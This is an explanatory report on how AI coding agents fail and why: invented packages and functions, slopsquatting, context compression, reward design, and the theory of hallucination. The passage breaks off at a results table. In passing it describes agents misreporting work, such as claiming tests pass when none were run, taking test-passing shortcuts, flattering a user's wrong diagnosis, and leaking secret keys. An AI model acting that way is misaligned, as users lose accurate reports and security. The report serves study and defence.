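# Common failure modes of AI coding agents: hallucination, repetition, leading questions and leaked secrets

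## What a coding agent does and what counts as a failure mode

An AI coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on the project until it returns a final message. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used examples. Common failures include inventing software packages, reporting work the agent never did, repeating itself, going along with a user's mistaken diagnosis, and putting passwords and access keys where strangers can read them. Most of these failures are easier to understand with some knowledge of how a run proceeds and how developers train the model.

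### The cycle of a run

The program around the model is the *harness* (some researchers write "scaffold" or "framework"). It supplies the model's tools, keeps the history and determines when a run ends. The model only takes in and produces text.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's request and other material and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a *tool call*, which is a request for an action such as printing the contents of a file. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the result (the *observation*) to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the turn.

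For the request "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The basic loop doesn't force that last step, and it doesn't compare the closing message with the state of the files. A message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" therefore ends the turn whether or not the file exists.

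Some harnesses do build in a check. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source agents. One of them, Aider, runs the tests itself after an edit and returns any errors to the model so it can try again. Seven of the 13 use the plain loop as their main structure. Among the others, Agentless runs a fixed series of ten stages with no feedback between them, and Moatless Tools explores a tree of alternative actions and scores the branches. The tools vary less than these structures, and every agent that lets the model choose its own actions can read, search, edit and execute code.

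A run's *trajectory* is its full record, with the model's text, tool calls and observations in order. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two trajectories for the same bug in Django, a Python web framework. The correct fix was a single line, and both agents used the same harness. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked the result several times and solved the task. The agent with GPT-4 took 36 steps. It found the right file but edited it over and over, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Both models are old now, but the example shows why the trajectory matters, since the step counts don't distinguish the two runs and the agents' closing messages might not either. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in a plain-text file on the user's machine, so a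 user can check the closing message against it.

### What the model receives at each step

Codex sends the model the entire conversation with every request because the server keeps no history between requests. According to Bolin, the prompt contains general instructions, tool definitions, the limits on file and network access, any standing project instructions, the current directory, the developer's message, and then every earlier tool call with its observation. The developer wrote only a small part of this. Claude Code also adds its own notes, for instance when a file the agent read earlier has changed on disk.

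The prompt contains a file's contents only if a tool call has opened the file or someone has pasted them in. Otherwise, whatever the model writes about the file is based on its training or on a guess from the file's name.

The model produces its output one *token* at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of these steps:

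$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The drawing is called *sampling*. A setting known as temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous it is. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, the chance of drawing that token is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the more often the model picks the most likely tokens. Sampling is one reason the same request can succeed one time and fail the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists inconsistent outputs from identical inputs among the known weaknesses of current systems.

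The model generates tool calls, package names and closing messages by this same process. It writes a package name as a series of probable tokens, and the name is checked against a registry only if the agent makes a tool call to do so. Each token also affects the ones after it. *Context Engineering*, a technical primer, notes that small choices, such as where a snippet of documentation appears in the prompt, can therefore change the output materially. The model's own earlier guesses also become part of the prompt, where they have the same status as the rest of the text.

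### The context window and compression

The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens, counting both input and output, that a model can handle in one call. A long run can fill it, but quality tends to decline before then. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models recall information less accurately as the window fills. One reason is that the usual model architecture relates every token to every other, so $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens makes ten billion. Another is that training data contains fewer long sequences than short ones. The decline is gradual and differs between models.

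When the window is nearly full, most harnesses replace older parts of the history with a summary. This is *compression*, which developers usually call compaction. In Claude Code, the model writes the summary. According to Anthropic, it keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool outputs, and the run continues from the summary plus the agent's five most recently used files. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that loads with every session.

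Rombaut found seven strategies among the 13 agents. The minimal mini-swe-agent has none and crashes when the window overflows. SWE-agent keeps the first and latest observations and drops those in between. Gemini CLI is the only agent that checks its summary, using an extra turn in which the model looks for critical information the summary has lost. Without such a check, the model's only history is a summary that may contain mistakes, and if the summary omits a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it.

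### Three stages of training

Training starts with *pre-training*, in which developers adjust the model to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples of existing text and code. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output is George W. Bush, followed by digressions about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. The training objective favours plausible continuations, so a true one scores better only where the training text makes it more probable.

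The next stage turns this predictor into an assistant through training on human preferences. Developers first show the model many requests paired with good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the standard method, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers $A$ and $B$ the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that people prefer $A$ is

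$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, then pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. Lambert's example is Tülu 3, which answers the same prompt about 2006 with two concise sentences on Bush and his terms of office. He also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want and that training can optimise for it too heavily. An annotator can prefer a confident, agreeable answer that is wrong.

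Developers also train coding agents with reinforcement learning on tasks that have automatic tests. The reward can be very crude. A sample program in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs the model's code against a test file and returns 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, builds its tasks from real changes to GitHub projects. Software restores a project to its state before a bug fix, the agent attempts the fix, and the project's own tests determine the reward. Such tests are inexpensive to run and fairly objective, but they can accept bad work. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger test suites exposed faulty programs that had passed the original tests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, point out that a pass/fail score also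 cannot distinguish careful debugging from poor debugging with the same result. The Qwen Team measured one consequence in the training runs of its model Qwen-Turbo. Overall, 60% of attempts passed the tests, but among the 4% that searched for a ready-made solution, 72% passed. A pass/fail reward will tend to encourage this shortcut. Because it scores only the final state of the code, it also gives the model no direct reason to describe its work accurately in the closing message.

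### What counts as a failure mode

A *failure mode* is a recurring pattern of failure with a recognisable sign and a cause. The sign is something a user can observe in the code, the trajectory or the closing message. The cause may be in the model's training, the harness or the contents of the prompt. Mehtiyev and Assunção similarly distinguish how a failure unfolds from why it happens. They analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, built on 14 models that included versions of Claude, GPT and Qwen, all on the same set of 500 tasks. When they compared different agents on the same task, longer runs were associated with success, the reverse of what earlier studies had found. The earlier correlation arose because hard tasks cause both long runs and failures, so a long run is not a failure mode. Gathering information before editing and checking the work afterwards were consistently associated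 with success. Agents with the same model agreed on far more tasks than agents with the same harness, which suggests that the model has more influence than the harness.

A single bug is not a failure mode. An agent that once writes "less than" where the code needs "less than or equal to" has made an ordinary programming mistake that code review is meant to catch. Because sampling varies the output, one bad run is only weak evidence of a failure mode, while the same mistake across many runs is much stronger evidence.

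A failure mode also differs from an attack by an outsider, such as planting hidden instructions in a web page for an agent to read, because it needs no adversary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats malfunctions and malicious use as separate kinds of risk. An adversary may still take advantage of a failure after it happens.

Agent failures are harder to separate from the effects of badly specified requests. When the Qwen Team reviewed its training tasks, it found instructions that were only a few words long and others that referred to private Slack discussions. No agent could have known what the people who wrote them wanted. But the team also argues that human intent is *always* underspecified to some degree, so there is no clear boundary. A reasonable test is whether the agent could have found the missing information in the request, in the project's files or by running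 a single command. If so, the failure is the agent's. Otherwise, the agent could still have asked, and it has also failed if it made something up and presented it as fact.

Model versions change within months, and a pattern common in one may be rare in the next, so this report gives the date and the models tested for every measurement. Harnesses also change quickly. Rombaut had to tie his analysis to specific versions of the code because several of the agents were under active development while he studied them.

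### An example: the "summarise" button

Suppose a developer runs a small news site and asks an agent to add a "summarise" button to the article page. The button should send the article's text to a paid text API (a service that other programs can call over the internet) and show the summary it returns. The provider charges for each request and identifies the customer by a private key. The project has automated tests, and the page's JavaScript runs in each visitor's browser.

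All four kinds of failure could occur in this one small job. The agent might import a package for the text API that no public registry contains, or report that "all tests pass" when the trajectory contains no test run. It might run the same build command a dozen times without an edit in between, and get the same error each time. If the finished button does nothing and the developer, assuming the API is down, asks for a workaround, the agent might add code to retry the request even though the browser's error log points to a misspelt function name. And it might write the private key into the page's JavaScript, where any visitor could copy it and run up charges on the developer's account.

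## Invented packages, functions and file names

For the "summarise" button, the agent needs code that calls the text API. Such code usually comes in a *package*, which is software that someone has published for others to use. Developers install packages with a one-line command from a public registry, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If the agent invents a package name, the command fails unless a stranger has since published something under that name. In that case the command installs the stranger's code, which is worse than failing.

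A *hallucination* is content stated as fact that neither the world nor the model's input supports. Code rarely states facts outright, but it relies on certain things existing. An import line needs a package, a function call needs a function that accepts those parameters, and a path such as `src/api/client.js` needs a file. If the package, function or file doesn't exist, the model has hallucinated it. An ordinary bug, such as a wrong comparison sign, refers only to things that exist.

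The same test works for calls to online services. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) counts generated code as hallucinated if it violates the service's published specification at least once. A request to the text API with a made-up `summary_style` field would count as hallucinated, even if every package in the project is real.

File names are the easiest to check, since the agent can list the directory. Opening a missing file returns an error, so the mistake tends to show up during the run. A wrong path in a configuration file or setup instructions can go unnoticed for longer, because nothing may open it until someone deploys the site.

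### Four hard cases

If a library drops a function in version 3, a call to that function is correct in a project on version 2 but wrong in a project on version 3, so the test has to use the version the project has installed. In the version 3 project, the call is a hallucination by the definition above, even though the model reproduced an outdated function rather than inventing one.

A correct import can look like an invented package when the import name differs from the package name. Python code that uses the image library OpenCV begins with `import cv2`, but the package on PyPI is `opencv-python`. The command `pip install cv2` would be wrong, because it fetches whatever package has exactly that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) therefore accepts an import name that belongs to a real package unless the model also used it in an install command. For each model tested,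 between 144 and 207 apparent hallucinations turned out to be correct imports, so measurements that skip this check overstate the problem.

Private packages are also missing from the public registries. A company may keep its internal code on its own server, and if the project's files point there, the agent hasn't invented anything. The name is still a risk, because a package manager can silently fetch a public package in place of an internal one with the same name. The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated this problem, called *dependency confusion*, in 2021, and it can happen without a language model.

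In the last case, someone has registered a package under a name that a model invented. The name is still a hallucination, because the package didn't exist when the model recommended it. Checking only whether the package exists today would miss the error, so Churilov compares each package's creation date with the time the model wrote the name.

*PackMonitor* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition that also includes names from the wrong ecosystem, such as a JavaScript package in a Python project.

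### How often models invent package names

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models invent packages. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from install commands in the output and also asked each model which packages its code or the task required, then compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

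Deleted packages, packages from another language and simple misspellings explain few of these names. Only 0.17% of the invented Python names belonged to packages that had once existed and since disappeared, and another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Only 13.4% of the names were within two characters of a real one, and nearly half were at least six characters away.

Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. So a large share of these errors are repeatable, and resampling won't remove them. Of the distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

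Churilov repeated the experiment with five newer models. In April 2026 he gave each model Spracklen's prompts, once per prompt, and collected 199,840 answers in total. In November 2026 he checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods per registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if every check failed to find it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Generations with an invented name | Python generations only | JavaScript generations only |
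|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

The models rank differently on the two overall rates, mainly because GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. An empty answer contains no invented package, so refusals lower the rate per generation.

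All five models' rates fall between that of the best model of 2024 and that year's commercial average, so commercial models seem to have changed little in two years. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the model for a list. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new set, is within the range of the commercial ones. But most of the open models from 2024 were much smaller, and Churilov warns that small models may still do as badly as they did then. The old prompts have also been public since January 2025, and if they were in the newer models' training data, the true rates are higher.

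Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Of these, 54 were one character away from the name of a registered package, so the shared inventions seem closer to real names than the 2024 ones did. He suggests two causes. One is that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and all the companies train on much the same tutorials. The other is that models apply naming conventions too broadly. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service` that look installable but exist only inside its main package.

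### From a rate to one developer's risk

If each request has probability $p$ of producing an invented name and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ requests is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

At 3.4% per generation, the highest rate in the table, the chance of at least one invented name in 20 requests is $1-0.966^{20}\approx 0.50$. For the same model, the chance is about 70% at the Python rate and about 20% at the JavaScript rate.

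The independence assumption is doubtful because one developer's requests tend to be similar. In the extreme case, 3.4% of topics would always produce an invented name and the rest never would. A developer who made all 20 requests about one topic would then have a 3.4% chance of meeting one, not 50%. The real chance is somewhere in between, and the 2024 repeat test, whose results peaked at zero and ten, suggests that topics differ a lot. This clustering lowers the average chance below 50%, but affected developers will see the same false name repeatedly.

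The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Half of Churilov's prompts came from Stack Overflow, and these produced invented names in 2.28% to 3.10% of mentions. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages, and the rate for those was 4.79% to 5.44%. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found a far wider spread with models that run on a user's own computer: 0 to 10% on routine coding prompts and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to elicit invented packages. An agent that edits an existing project probably has fewer occasions to name a new package than either test provides. The 3.4% also applies to a model that answers once without tools, whereas an agent can try the install and see the error. The even chance therefore illustrates how small rates add up and isn't a forecast for a typical week of work.

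### Why "it installs" proves nothing

*Slopsquatting* is the practice of publishing malicious software under a name that models tend to invent and waiting for people to install it. It is possible because some invented names recur, which makes them predictable. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it in April 2025. The name alludes to typosquatting, the older practice of registering names that people type by mistake.

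Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. A failed install reveals an invented package name, but a successful one shows only that somebody has registered it. That person may have no connection with the service the package is named after. The install command can also run the package's own code before the project calls any of its functions. Passing tests don't show that the package is safe, because a malicious package can also do its advertised job.

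Within roughly six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names that Churilov checked, or about 1%. His list of shared names had become public by mistake on April 30, 2026, one day after he reported it to PyPI's security team and a security company, and it stayed public until November. He could therefore compare the published names with about 2,200 others that he had never published, and he found no visible difference in how often people registered them. The test was small and could only have detected a jump from 1% to about 10%.

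At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the remaining 22, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names. He also found at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past and that the models still suggest. Slopsquatting is therefore real but so far uncommon. The names shared by all five models are the most worrying, because registering one could reach users of every model. Outsiders can't register every one of these names, because PyPI prohibits some and four of the npm names are in a namespace that belongs to Ember.

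### The react-codeshift case

In a case from January 2026, an invented package name had spread through instructions for agents. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of Aikido, a company that sells security software, describes how he found it. He was searching public code for commands that begin with `npx`, which downloads an npm package and runs it, and checking whether the packages existed. `react-codeshift` did not. Its name looks like a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

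Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a single change on October 17, 2025, which added 47 machine-written *skills* to a public project. A skill is a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. At least two of the 47 included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`. Other developers copied the project, one of them into more than 30 of their own projects. By the time Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. He published an empty package, so nobody was harmed.

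The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to automatic copying and security scanners. Over the next five days it had between one and four a day. He thinks these came from agents following the skill, because in his experience downloads of unused packages drop to zero. That is plausible, but five days of such small counts can't rule out other sources, such as a curious developer.

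An agent that ran this command would have taken the name from its prompt, where it appeared in a file that looked like documentation, rather than inventing it. The usual advice to let agents read documentation would therefore not have helped. Models also invent skills. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models recommending skills repeat some nonexistent names in up to 7.8 of 10 attempts, and that models from different companies invent the same ones.

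### Functions, parameters and version numbers

There is less evidence on invented functions than on invented packages, partly because functions have no central registry to check against. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on library functions that had changed. Some programs used the new version of a function but still failed to run. Wrong use of the function caused over half of these failures, including incorrect parameters (26.6%) and invented behaviour (16%). In one example, the model passed an integration rule called "genz-malek" to a function in SciPy, a scientific library that has no rule by that name. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a typical function call is wrong.

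Version numbers are easier to check. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* found that GPT-5 invented 27.76% of its upgrade recommendations across nearly 37,000 software components. Sonatype's March 2026 follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, found a rate of about one in four for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about one in 16 for the best of the newer models. But the newer models also advised no change for about 33% of components, up from about 17%, so part of the improvement comes from abstaining more often. Abstaining is better than inventing a version and usually harmless, since 93 to 95% of those components had no known vulnerability, but it leaves known vulnerabilities unfixed in the rest. Sonatype sells the live data it recommends as the solution, and its comparison with its own product needs independent confirmation.

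### Agents that can look things up

A coding agent can check a name before it uses it. The clearest test of whether this helps used GitHub project addresses, which are much like package names. These addresses have the form owner/project, but a developer who asks for a copy usually gives only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models without tools for the command to copy 15 projects. The models named the wrong owner 0.9% of the time for famous projects from 2013 to 2018 and 92.4% of the time for popular projects from 2025.

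The team then ran three models inside the coding agent Cursor CLI on five recent projects. When the agent searched the web first, 93.4% of the addresses were correct. When it didn't, 99.1% were wrong. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the models chose whether to search, but with almost every address wrong without a search, it is hard to explain the difference any other way.

Whether the models searched depended on trivial differences in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone" one of the projects, but it searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for cloning it. With the same change in wording, Gemini 3 Flash went from searching in 95% of runs to 10%. A harness that only offers a search tool therefore gives much less protection than one that requires a lookup.

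The evidence for packages is weaker. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models, then ran the ten tasks with the most invented names by hand in coding agents. Claude Code and Codex produced about half as many invented names as the plain models, and Cursor with live documentation and web search produced fewer still, though not zero. Ten tasks is a small sample, and tasks chosen for their bad results will often look better on a second run anyway. Park's example of an invented name, `opentelemetry`, is the correct import name of a real Python library, so his counts probably include some of the false alarms that Churilov removed.

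The more recent *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) includes a baseline test of Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands with ordinary instructions. Each agent ran install commands for invented packages at a rate below 3.5%. The tasks differ from Churilov's, so the results can't be used to judge whether agents do better than plain models, but agents with a terminal do sometimes try to install packages whose names they have made up.

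### Remedies

Adding documentation to the prompt has the largest measured effect on invented functions. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, structured documentation raised the rate of programs that ran by 57.42% compared with a short description of the change, more than a larger model or extra reasoning did. Software can also check the code after it is written, as *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) does by comparing generated calls with the library's documentation without running them. It raised fewer false alarms than language models acting as judges, but it still misses some errors. An agent can do the equivalent by reading the installed library's files before writing the call and running the code afterwards.

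Spracklen and colleagues tried three changes to two small open models to reduce invented packages. Putting descriptions of relevant real packages in the prompt lowered the rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 12.24% for DeepSeek Coder and from 26.28% to 13.40% for CodeLlama. Asking the model to check its own names helped DeepSeek a little and CodeLlama hardly at all. Further training on valid answers lowered DeepSeek's rate to 2.66%, but roughly halved its score on a standard programming test, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* instead monitors package names while the model is generating them. Methods that rely on a list of existing names can't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it, a weakness that Spracklen and colleagues pointed out.

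A registry check should cover more than whether the name exists. Raj and Sahu also score the name and its registry record for signs of risk, and they map import names to package names so that `cv2` isn't flagged. A person can also check who published the package, when, and whether the project's official site links to it. These checks should happen before installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that no mainstream package manager verifies a package's authenticity before running its code. It proposes giving the model a short security instruction and automatically checking the name, source and version before each install. Together, these closed most of the gap in its tests.

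Many projects also have a *lockfile*, which records the exact version of every installed package and usually a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. An install that strictly follows the lockfile fails if anything doesn't match. This protects packages the team has already accepted, but it doesn't stop an agent from adding a malicious one, because the lockfile records any new package, good or bad. The addition does appear as a changed line in the file, so a reviewer who reads that line can catch it.

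A real package can still be a poor choice. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in public projects. When agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with a publicly known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for human developers, though the two groups may have had different tasks. A safe version was available for 87% of the vulnerable versions the agents picked. For the "summarise" button, the developer can take the package name from the text API provider's documentation and check the version against a vulnerability database.

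## Why a model states a guess as a fact

Models usually write an invented package name as confidently as a real one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that pre-training makes such errors unavoidable in a base model, and that later training and testing reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. An expanded version from April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments.

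### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

The first premise compares writing valid text with recognising it. A language model gives every text a probability, so it can also serve as a classifier that labels statements valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. They prove that

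$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the base model is an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the classifier mislabels.
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of plausible valid texts and plausible errors.
- $\delta$ is a calibration gap. It compares the total probability of all texts above the threshold under the model with their total probability in the training distribution.

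The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. An error that the classifier accepts has a probability under the model above the threshold of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Its weight in the test is half that threshold, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. Valid texts that the classifier rejects fall below the threshold. When $\delta$ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's probability there, and errors make up the rest.

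For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones is about 0.005. A model with $\delta=0$ that mislabels 20% of the test must then generate errors at least 39% of the time.

Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. But the bound still allows for systems that never hallucinate. For example, a program could answer from a database and a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know", though it would have a large $\delta$.

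### Facts without a pattern

How much the bound matters depends on how hard the classification is. Spelling follows rules, so a model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen. A stranger's birthday follows no rule, and a model that never met the date in training can't infer it. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

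$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The *singleton rate*, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by $N$. The last term shrinks slowly as $N$ grows and is about 0.015 at 100 million examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong.

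The singleton rate is an estimate of how much the sample has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sample consists of facts that appeared once, about a fifth of future questions will concern facts that never appeared. The facts that appeared once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Developers try to remove these errors after pre-training, and the third premise explains why some survive. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which grades software patches by whether they pass unit tests.

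The rule can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

The proposed remedy is to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, give 0 for "I don't know", and state the rule in the question. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has the expected score

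$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score of a guess is positive only if $p>t$. With $t=0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). A guess at 50% confidence then scores $0.5\times 1-0.5\times 3=-1$ on average, so abstaining is better. At 90% confidence, a guess scores 0.6 on average.

Training, like leaderboards, can give coding agents an incentive to guess. When rewards depend only on whether the tests pass, an agent that stops and admits it can't identify the right package gets no reward.

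### Invented names in code

Some facts about code follow patterns, and others are arbitrary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives spelling and parentheses as examples of consistent patterns, where errors disappear as models grow. Package names follow patterns only in part. Naming conventions make `react-codeshift` a sensible name for a tool that updates React code, but they don't determine whether anyone has registered it. The model can therefore assign the invented name as much probability as a real one. Similarly, if a library has functions called `load_csv` and `load_json`, then `load_yaml` looks likely whether or not it exists.

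Naming conventions may also explain why invented package names recur, because they concentrate guesses on a few candidates. This fits the repeat test by Spracklen and colleagues, in which many prompts produced the same invented name in all ten attempts. When every possible answer is equally likely to be right, as the second bound assumes, guesses should scatter instead, as DeepSeek's three dates did.

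The GitHub addresses tested by Spira and colleagues also fit the argument. Models almost always gave the right owner for famous older projects but not for projects from 2025, which probably appeared rarely or never in their training data. Scholarly references fit less well. Most publications are mentioned several times online, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The same could be true of well-documented packages.

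*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as whatever belongs to the distribution of training documents. By that definition, `react-codeshift` became a fact once its name had spread through public code, and a package released after training is a hallucination. The 2025 argument avoids this problem by allowing any set of texts to count as errors, but it assumes that the training data contain none of them. According to that paper, the errors in real training data should make models worse.

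### How a model comes to treat a name as known

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces part of what happens inside a model, which these bounds don't describe. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They approximated it with a model built from *features*, units of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept. They then checked the resulting hypotheses by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

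When the team asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features was active, as it apparently is by default for any user's question. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names suppressed that group, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the team strengthened the known-name features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

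A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, and Claude declined to answer when they were substantially suppressed. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude declined without any intervention. An invented package name made of familiar parts, such as `react` and `codeshift`, might lead a model to answer in the same way. This is a conjecture, because the experiments didn't involve packages.

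An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), found a similar mechanism. Changing a chat model's internal signals for known and unknown names made it refuse questions about known ones or invent details about unknown ones. The researchers found these signals in the base model, which suggests that later training reused an existing mechanism to produce refusals.

Lindsey and colleagues needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Their results are good evidence that such a mechanism exists in this model, but don't show how many hallucinations it causes or whether newer models work the same way.

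### Whether different scoring would change behaviour

The scoring argument was at first "entirely theoretical", as Vempala says in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 work. The 2026 version tests it with four models from 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table shows mean scores, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the last column, the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

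| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

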